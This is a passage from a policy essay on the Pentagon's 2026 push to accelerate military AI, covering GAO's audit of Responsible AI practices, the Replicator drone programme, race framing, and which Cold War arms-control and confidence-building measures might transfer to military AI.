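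Trump included some limits, calling for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and barring its use for censorship or unlawful surveillance of Americans, according to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The civil liberties group EPIC dismissed the passages on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

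Hegseth had also ordered that, within 180 days, contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use." Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth refused and tried to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The June directive tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The administration deliberately removed supplier-imposed limits, which can serve as a safeguard when official testing is weak, although companies answer to shareholders rather than voters.

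On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt. Hegseth chose the name because in 1415 an outnumbered English army beat the French with a new technology, the longbow, which is what an offset strategy aims to do. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, pointed out that France went on to win the war. The Second Offset was supposed to beat a mass of cheap weapons with a few expensive and accurate ones, whereas Hegseth's command is meant to beat expensive weapons with a mass of cheap drones.

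A memo of 30 November set the timetable. The Pentagon is to discuss new powers for the command with Congress by the end of December and send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should start work by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law, but the officials in charge wrote that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The milestones Vincent lists concern people and authority, and none is a test. That is normal for a headquarters, but this one is meant to build drones rapidly, so much will depend on which testing rules it inherits.

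### What GAO found in ten AI projects

GAO auditors had meanwhile been examining how the Pentagon applies its principles for safe AI, which it calls Responsible AI. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon's AI office told them that it had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true total was higher.

GAO surveyed ten organisations about one project each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically and AI agents. GAO compared them with six guidelines from a 2021 memo, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon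 Responsible AI* (2026) give most of the results.

| What GAO asked or checked | Result among ten |
|---|---|
| Do the project's requirements match the guidelines? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone monitor the system's output continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Has the organisation set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |
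| Has it taken steps towards oversight activities? | Seven had |

The six offices that found risks may be the more careful ones, because a team has to look for risks to find them. The three that did not know about monitoring are more worrying. AI can fail when conditions change, as Maven's models did in new countries, and without monitoring the first sign of failure may be a bad strike. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage. She also said the guidelines came from a memo and were not binding, so none of the ten had broken a requirement.

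Officials gave practical reasons for the gaps. They wanted more access to people who understood the guidelines. A Marine Corps respondent said that the tools for applying the guidelines were not available on classified networks. An Air Force respondent said that companies kept the data and design of their models secret, which makes the models hard for a buyer to check. Nobody is quoted as saying that a race with China left no time.

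The bodies meant to support Responsible AI were also weak. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services compare their experience, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organisations told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had in those months. The AI office had authority to fill ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. As of April 2026, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

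Most of these problems predate Hegseth's order. GAO ran the survey from 12 June to 14 August 2025, about five months before he signed the order. The council stopped meeting before he took office, and officials said it had lapsed because of competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage the risks of AI. So an early rush to adopt AI, along with other safety work, had crowded out the council. The order is more likely to affect what happens next, because it directs the AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with Hegseth's priorities.

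GAO warned that ten projects could not represent all 378. It did not examine how well any of them worked or whether anyone had cancelled a test. It recommended that the council get a charter and that the Pentagon fill its staffing gaps. The Pentagon agreed by email, but GAO told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October.

### Replicator, an earlier race with China

The leaders of an earlier programme, Replicator, did name China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. She said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. This is a clear example of offset framing.

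The Pentagon set aside roughly $1 billion for Replicator over two budget years and picked some existing drones, including the Switchblade 600, which Ukrainian troops had used. By the August 2025 deadline, the program had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command. Technical trouble was part of the reason. Reuters reported that in a Navy trial off California in the summer of 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck.

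Replicator shows that naming a rival can lead officials to set an ambitious deadline without producing the weapons. Hicks also promised that the drones would follow Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's ethical principles, and she did not call testing a blocker. The rivalry with China was as strong in 2023 as in 2026, and she described it more directly than Hegseth did. By 2026, the political leadership and its view of rules had changed. Two programmes are too few to prove much, but they suggest that framing military AI as a race does not by itself decide how officials treat testing.

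### Other reasons for the hurry

The 30-day rule is the best clue that the pressure for speed came from the American AI industry. Hegseth tied the deadline to American companies' release dates, so it would still apply if China stopped developing military AI. He described the race as "fueled" by commercial innovation at home. Michael said that the Pentagon would "match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Consumers and companies get new models within days, and soldiers and clerks notice when their tools are a year behind.

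Impatience with procurement was just as strong. In his January speech Hegseth complained of staff and committee cycles that last "months and years". An April 2026 GAO report partly supports him. *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong*, which summarises the report, notes that ordinary federal contracts can take up to two years to award. Officials from an Army AI project told GAO that spending five years developing a system and then simply maintaining it does not suit AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs similarly said that by the time many agencies move from a pilot to full use, the technology is no longer new. That department has no foreign rival, so the pressure to speed up procurement would exist even without one.

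The war in Ukraine showed the military value of rapid updates. Hegseth wrote in a July 2025 memorandum that drones had caused most of that year's casualties there, and both armies constantly change their drones and jammers. The January order does not mention Ukraine, but its call for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" fairly describes what the war required. Soldiers under attack have good reason to accept software finished the night before, but it is much less clear that a peacetime headquarters does.

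Companies had an interest in the policy too. Hegseth gave his January speech at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and announced plans to put Grok, the model made by Musk's AI company, on Pentagon networks. In September he asked Musk, the former politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the drone maker Anduril, to lead a study called Project Meridian. These ties show that company leaders had access to Hegseth, but not that the companies wrote the policy. The companies also disagreed with each other, as Anthropic's lawsuit shows.

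The dates also count against rivalry as the main cause. The cut to the testing office, the launch of GenAI.mil and the spread of Maven all came before the order. The Pentagon counted its 378 uses of AI a month after Hegseth signed the order, so nearly all of them must have been under way already. Race talk probably explains better than the other causes why the order tells officials to weigh the risks of untested software as if the country were at war, because that reasoning depends on having an enemy. The pace of commercial AI can explain why an official wants new models within 30 days, but not this wartime approach to risk.

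### Experiments on race talk

The most direct experiment would give officers the same test results for a weapon, tell half of them that China was about to field something similar, and compare how many approved it. No published study seems to have done this with military officials, so the available evidence is less direct.

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The rules and rewards were the same for everyone, but some students were told it was called the Community Game and others the Wall Street Game. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, and about one-third in the first round of the Wall Street Game. The name also mattered in a second experiment, with Israeli pilots, while the players'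 reputations for cooperating did not predict what they did.

This suggests that calling a situation a race could change what people do in it. In *Social Framing Effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) found that the effect of the name disappeared when only one player had a real choice, and also when the players moved one after the other. People seem to have used the name to guess what the other player would do, without changing what they wanted for themselves.

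If officials respond in the same way, talk of a race would mainly make them expect the rival to cut its tests. In the two-rival example, that expectation matters only if officials fear falling behind more than they value being ahead, as many probably do. China publishes almost nothing about its tests, so the Pentagon and the Chinese military are also more like players who move without seeing each other's choices. Calling the situation a race could therefore affect what officials decide. But students playing for small rewards are in a very different position from officers approving a weapon, and the prisoner's dilemma has no equivalent of a failed test.

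Simulation games are more directly relevant. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act for governments and AI companies. Races were common and destabilising, and good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate. However, the game gives players competing goals from the start, and no comparison group played without a race. The sessions are good evidence that intelligent people race when they think they are in a race, but they do not show whether the word "race" itself matters.

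### The case for moving fast

Supporters of the order can fairly say that critics consider the harm haste can do but ignore the harm done by delay. In February 2005 Marines in Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 armoured trucks that could survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make them a priority until 2007, and troops died in lighter vehicles in the meantime. No accident report attributes such deaths to a slow process, so officials have less reason to fear them than deaths in a crash.

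According to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Michael makes a similar argument about AI. He says the Pentagon has historically deployed too little of it. Without a new AI system, the military usually relies on an old database and tired staff, and the strike on the school in Minab shows how badly these can fail. Slow adoption could also weaken deterrence if a rival believed that American forces could not adapt during a war.

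The argument is strongest for frequent updates. Suppose a new model makes mistakes in 5% of tasks and the one it replaces in 10%. An office that gives its model 1,000 tasks a day and waits 60 days for a trial will get 3,000 more mistakes than if it had switched at once. In that case, waiting is the riskier choice. Hegseth wrote that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day".

The office in this example knows the error rates, but a real office would need a trial to measure them. A better score on public tests is weak evidence that a model will perform better with military data, under jamming or when used by a hurried officer. A new model can also fail in ways that its users have not learned to notice, even if it fails less often overall.

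The Pentagon's purchase of armoured trucks is a better guide to speeding up military AI than the memorandum's language about blockers. Once the Pentagon decided it needed the trucks quickly, it blast-tested sample trucks at a test range before placing its largest orders, and ran other tests while factories were already building. This saved time while keeping the test that mattered most to the people inside. The equivalent for the 30-day rule would be a short trial of each new model on the task where a mistake would do the most harm. The results would go to someone other than the chief AI office, which has to rank AI projects by speed and impact.

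## Which Cold War measures could work for military AI

The United States could put each new AI model through a short trial without another government's agreement. Most of the Cold War measures needed a second government's cooperation and worked best when each side could check whether the other was complying. A captain could film a ship that came too close, and inspectors could watch a crew cut up a missile, but outsiders can observe much less about software.

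For each measure, it therefore helps to ask what the other side had to see or count during the Cold War, what the equivalent would be for AI, what would stop the measure from working now, and who has proposed it.

### What governments have agreed since 2023

In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not binding, but it asks governments to test military AI rigorously for each well-defined use and throughout a system's life, which few other international texts do. Hegseth's 2026 order, which lists testing among the blockers to AI, is hard to reconcile with that request. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre anticipated this problem in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They thought that public principles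 could help careful officials win arguments inside a bureaucracy, but that a government can discredit its principles by plainly acting against them.

A series of summits on military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, has produced similar principles. At the latest one, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement leaves open how AI may shape that decision beforehand, for instance by classifying a radar signal as a missile. Within weeks, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that governments had to consider more than the person who makes the final decision. Su and Chernavski (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and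 Nuclear Weapons*, suggested talks on how much human control is enough and how far, if at all, AI should be used in nuclear systems.

Donald Trump and Xi added two things during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. They set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The American and Chinese statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together, use nearly the same words on both points. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting also says that AI must stay under human control, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

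The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding on CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover every target that Maven recommends, while the second would allow a fully autonomous weapon in any operation that a general had ordered. Neither government has explained which version it means or what counts as involvement, which could include an officer clicking "accept" every few seconds.

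The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). At the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026).

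According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about two in the morning on the last night the draft still had members "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts agree on the outcome. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and that members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chairman called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had agreed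 no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Nearly everything agreed so far on military AI is voluntary. According to Lawfare, governments choose voluntary measures because treaties have become hard to conclude and even to keep, and because an American president can accept a non-binding commitment without asking Congress. The Cold War measures that have lasted best were also modest.

### Rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles

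The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement regulated behaviour that sailors could see, such as how close a ship came, what course it took and whether it shone searchlights on another ship's bridge. Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set similar rules for uncrewed aircraft and ships. These rules would avoid the hardest problem in controlling software, which is that outsiders cannot inspect the code, because anyone nearby can see what a drone does.

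Horowitz and Scharre want special rules for autonomous systems because those they knew in 2021, unlike a human captain, could not follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Today's language models interpret such an order far better. But the other side still can't tell whether a shot from an uncrewed boat was a political signal or a fault, and if the boat has lost its radio link, even its owners can't call it back.

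Maritime prize law, which began in the 12th century, has been cited as an earlier precedent. It gave rules to warships and privateers that had to act on their own once at sea, covering which ships they could attack, how ships marked themselves and how to provide for a captured ship's crew.

A country could also announce on its own that its uncrewed vehicles will fire only if someone fires at them first. If every country did this, no vehicle would shoot first on purpose. But the rule depends on software correctly judging whether a vehicle is under fire. Suppose the software is wrong in one encounter out of 10,000, and such vehicles meet rivals 20 times a day. That makes 7,300 encounters a year and a mistaken shot about every 16 months. Only realistic trials could show whether the true error rate was one in 10,000 or one in 100, so encounter rules need to be backed by testing.

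Other obstacles are political. States abandon rules that would deprive them of a war-winning weapon, as they did in the First World War, when submarines could not follow prize law without surfacing, which made them easy to sink. The United States and China have agreements from 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents have continued. A country may also feel freer to harass a machine than a crew. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, and Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019. Neither incident killed anyone, however, which made both easier to settle. Uncrewed vehicles also record almost everything, so the yearly reviews that made the 1972 agreement work would have plenty of footage, if the navies were willing to reveal what their cameras can see.

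Two additional measures look weaker. One is to mark vehicles with paint, lights or a radio signal to show how autonomous they are. A false marking would be easy to make and hard to expose, and an observer could misread an honest one. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest placing some areas off limits to autonomous systems, but admit that the most dangerous areas are disputed ones, where staying out may look like giving up a claim.

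The idea has some Chinese support. CNAS notes that Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued in February 2020 for measures on military AI that drew on the 1972 agreement. He later extended the argument to cyber weapons and space in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, describes a grant to CNAS for a workshop to look for weaknesses in the autonomous incidents proposal through games and stress tests. This seems the right next step because nobody has tried the idea.

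### A channel for AI incidents

A hotline requires someone to answer and a reason to believe what that person says, but it doesn't require either side to count anything the other has. An AI version would let one government tell the other that something its software had done was not an attack.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made the most detailed recent proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Jiang's case for a military hotline, as summarised in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), starts from cyber defence. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious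 activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A call could establish that the first action was accidental or unauthorised, or that the first country was still investigating it.

The last of these messages may be the most useful, because an officer could send it before knowing the answer. But the political scientist Carla Freeman, whom AsiaOne cites, doubts that Chinese officers could send even that. Chinese officials did not take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. A cyber exchange between automated systems could be over in minutes.

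Cold War practice suggests a partial remedy. The American and Soviet navies agreed on a table of signals in advance, so a captain could send one without permission from Moscow or Washington. China and the United States could agree on a few fixed messages and authorise duty officers to send them. The risk reduction centres of 1987 also stayed in use because they carried routine launch notices as well as bad news. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Beijing and Washington need a habit of talking before a crisis.

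The warning channel that the presidents agreed on in September is still mostly a plan. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents with its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel is more likely to carry warnings about software that has strayed into a rival's network than about models that have failed at home. A government gains by explaining the first kind of incident quickly, much as it gains by announcing a missile test, but telling a rival about a failure at home would only expose a weakness.

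A Brookings article separates measures that make an AI crisis less likely from measures that limit the harm once one begins. An incident channel mostly limits harm, and it does not discourage haste before a crisis.

### Notice of exercises and deployments

Cold War notifications of military exercises depended on troop and tank numbers, which satellites could roughly check. As an equivalent for autonomous systems, Horowitz and Scharre propose advance notice of deployments into disputed areas, with a military contact who can answer questions about how the vehicles will behave.

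Advance notice of exercises could work for ships and large aircraft, since a rival would see them arrive and could compare them with the notice. For everything else, it is much harder to set a threshold for when notice is required. Maven lets a small team do the work of a very large one, so a rule based on the number of people would miss the exercise that most deserved notice. A rule based on the number of drones would not distinguish a thousand remotely piloted drones from a thousand autonomous ones. The most important change may be a software update, which would not be visible in photographs.

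Secrecy is the other difficulty with giving notice. A military that sends drones into disputed waters, unlike a government that tests a missile, often wants to watch without attracting attention, and announcing the drones would prevent that. Notice therefore suits a large exercise with uncrewed vehicles near a border, where surprise frightens the neighbours and doesn't benefit the organiser. In their September proposals, Sisson and Jiang concentrate on red lines and a hotline instead.

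### Talks on doctrine and on testing

At the 1990 Vienna seminar, officers could compare what a general said about his doctrine with the forces they knew he had. Similar talks on military AI would cover which decisions a military leaves to machines and at which step a person can still stop them. Officers could learn little about this from visible forces, so they would have to rely more on what the other side told them.

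Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because two countries could otherwise use the phrase for very different amounts of automation. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue ran into this problem early and wrote a glossary, which they published in August 2024. Brookings (2025) also reports that they had agreed on human control of nuclear launches before Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle that November. This shows that experts can find wording that both governments later accept, though it does not prove that the presidents took the idea from the dialogue.

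China, like the United States, wants both restraint in military AI and the weapons themselves. AI is a formal responsibility of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, while American policy is spread across the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. In a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated the point in Geneva and said that weapons should remain under human control. China also insists that AI safety must not become an excuse for technological barriers, which Washington will take as a complaint about its limits on chip exports. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", citing AI-directed strikes in the war on Iran.

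Chinese scholars disagree a little about where to begin. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* argues that any confidence-building between the two countries requires an effort to get past the security dilemma. If that means relations must improve first, the Cold War is a counterexample, since the 1972 naval agreement was signed during the rivalry and survived the invasion of Afghanistan. A publication from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) draws that lesson from the same history and recommends small practical steps over a grand bargain. Another CISS article proposes starting the renewed dialogue with the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, especially in cyberattacks and biology. That is probably the easiest place to start, but it could postpone discussion of weapons.

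Talks could also cover testing practices, which no Cold War agreement did. The United States and China plan to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Horowitz and Scharre suggest that governments publish how they test weapons but not the results. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of weapons, recommending them to other countries without releasing its own.

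Test results are sensitive because an opponent can use a weapon's known failures to defeat it. An opponent could use a report that Maven struggles in bad weather to decide when to move its tanks. The Pentagon made a version of this argument in 2026 when it stopped publishing its testing office's reports. Even test methods can help a rival, because a rival that learns to test well will field weapons that work.

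Sharing methods with a rival is more worthwhile the more the rival's accidents would harm the country doing the sharing. Suppose better methods cut the rival's chance of an accident from 20% to 2%, and an accident would do 10 units of harm to the sharing country, perhaps by starting a crisis. Sharing then reduces that country's expected harm by 1.8 units. If it puts the chance of war at 1%, sharing is worthwhile as long as the rival's more reliable weapon would cause that country less than 180 units of extra damage in that war. So the case for sharing is strong for software that warns of nuclear attack, where a mistake could kill people in both countries, and weak for a drone that mainly endangers its own operators.

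### Limits with inspection

The 1990 conventional forces treaty counted tanks, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed. Tanks are expensive and hard to hide, and a missile cut in half is permanently disabled. But a military can copy software in seconds at no cost, delete it before an inspection and restore it afterwards. The same drone can also be remotely piloted one day and autonomous the next.

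Inspectors could check a large arsenal for banned software by sampling it, if they were able to read the code. Suppose a treaty bans a certain kind of targeting software, and a country secretly installs it on a tenth of its 10,000 drones. Inspectors who could read the code on 50 randomly chosen drones would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of missing every violation. But no military would let a rival read that code, because the rival would learn how to deceive the drones. The owner could also send out the banned version by radio an hour after the inspectors left.

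Limits are more likely to work when they apply to a physical feature, such as whether a bomber has a crew on board. Horowitz and Scharre propose a ban on uncrewed aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear weapons and return to base, which would not cover missiles or bombs. When they wrote, they knew of no country that had deployed such a craft, which should make a ban easier, though Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle.

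Most of the proposed red lines have no such visible mark. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from independently deciding on the use of nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. An outsider could see that such an attack had happened but not whether a person had ordered it. The rules could still be useful because a government that had promised that only humans could order such an attack would find it harder to blame a machine.

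Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a ban on fully automatic nuclear retaliation also has a drawback. It would remove the reassurance that may have made Soviet leaders more willing to wait before launching once they had Perimeter.

If any text the UN experts produce by 2028 restricts what software may do, compliance with it will be just as hard to verify. Some observers want willing countries to write a treaty outside the consensus process. That would be quicker, but the countries most likely to race would probably stay out.

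### National testing laws

The American law of 1983 required no Soviet action or foreign inspection. An equivalent for AI would require software that helps choose targets to undergo an independent trial, with ordinary users and realistic data, before it goes into use, and a shorter trial after each major update. The results could go to commanders and Congress in secret to avoid helping an adversary.

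The obstacles are domestic. The 1983 law and Directive 3000.09 barely apply to software such as Maven, the testing office has shrunk, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. A law requiring a six-month trial of every update would probably fail because officials would find ways around it. A law that required a short trial for the most dangerous uses and exempted office chatbots would have a better chance.

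Proposals for domestic measures are less developed than the diplomatic ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours enforceable limits on military AI, wants Congress to build on a framework by Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic member, for overseeing AI in military operations. Horowitz and Scharre would have national leaders publicly emphasise and fund testing. They point out that testing in peacetime has little downside as long as nobody uses the risk of accidents as an excuse to do nothing, and that the choice to test becomes harder in a war.

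Nobody outside China could check whether it had adopted a similar rule. But Lonergan observes that China sees AI as a risk to the ruling party as well as to international security, which gives its leaders their own reason to test.

### Cheating, delay and bad timing

The most common objection to agreements with a rival is that the rival will break them. Horowitz and Scharre take this seriously, and add that democracies may suffer more because their own officials tend to enforce what the country has signed. A country that gave up a weapon could lose a war if its rival secretly kept its own. Few of the measures proposed for AI would require giving up a weapon, so under most of them a country would lose little if its rival cheated, and it could accept that risk. Lonergan notes that the September dialogue and channel would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and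 that they have no means of enforcement.

The weakness of this reply is that an agreement may change very little if it is safe to sign because everyone would have behaved that way anyway. Horowitz and Scharre say almost as much about human control of nuclear launches, which states would presumably promise only if it already matched their practice. The benefit would then be reassurance, since a rival that knows about the practice has one less reason to expect the worst. RYAN, the Soviet effort to detect preparations for a nuclear first strike, shows how much a government can fear when it lacks such knowledge.

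Another objection is that restraint slows only the side that takes it seriously. This hardly applies to hotlines or encounter rules, which delay no weapon. It can apply to testing, but in the two-rival example only when the benefit of being first outweighs the added risk of an accident. Otherwise testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Nobody has produced good evidence that China is fielding untested AI. The objection also assumes that the untested weapon works. The Sergeant York did not, so the Army would have gained nothing by receiving it sooner.

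Some fear that diplomacy will arrive too late. Brazil's ambassador complained in Geneva that technology was moving faster than diplomats, and activists say that drones that choose their own targets have already been used in a few places, though not yet widely. Delay is a serious problem for a ban on a type of weapon, since armies rarely give up what already works for them, but it matters much less for rules of behaviour. The 1972 agreement came after years of dangerous encounters, which had taught both navies what the rules needed to cover. Early rules can also fail. Horowitz and Scharre recall that governments around 1900 foresaw the danger of air attack and poison gas but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons that eventually appeared.

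### From most to least transferable

The measures below are listed by how easily they could transfer from the Cold War to AI, not by how much good each would do. Sisson, quoted by Xiao, says there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI crisis is, and without such an estimate nobody can confidently rank the measures by benefit.

| Order | Measure | What the other side must see | Main obstacle for AI |
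|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National testing laws | Nothing | Frequent updates; weak support at home |
| 2 | Rules for encounters | How a vehicle behaves | Disputed areas; temptation to harass machines |
| 3 | Incident channel | Nothing, but it must believe the message | Slow answers; no agreed threshold |
| 4 | Talks on doctrine and testing | Whether practice fits the words | Undefined terms; little visible evidence |
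| 5 | Notice of exercises and deployments | Vehicles on the move | No sensible threshold; secrecy |
| 6 | Limits with inspection | Code | Copying, updates and secrecy |

Testing laws come first because a country can adopt them without a partner. They are also the only measure on the list that directly addresses haste, since the others mostly make accidents between forces rarer or less dangerous. But that advantage depends on a government wanting to know about its own failures, and the American record since 2025 makes this less certain than it seemed when Congress passed its testing law.

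Encounter rules rank above the incident channel because each side can check day to day whether the other is following them and raise complaints at a yearly meeting, so problems show up early. A channel may seem to work for years and then go unanswered in a crisis, as the existing military line did in 2023. The reverse order would also be reasonable, because the two presidents have already agreed to create the channel.

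Talks rank above notices mainly because they are easier to arrange and have already begun, at least among experts. They could also make the lower-ranked measures more practical. If two militaries agreed on what "autonomous" means, they could use that definition in notices and perhaps in a ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers. That ban belongs near the top of the list, apart from other limits, because inspectors could verify it just by checking whether a bomber has a cockpit.
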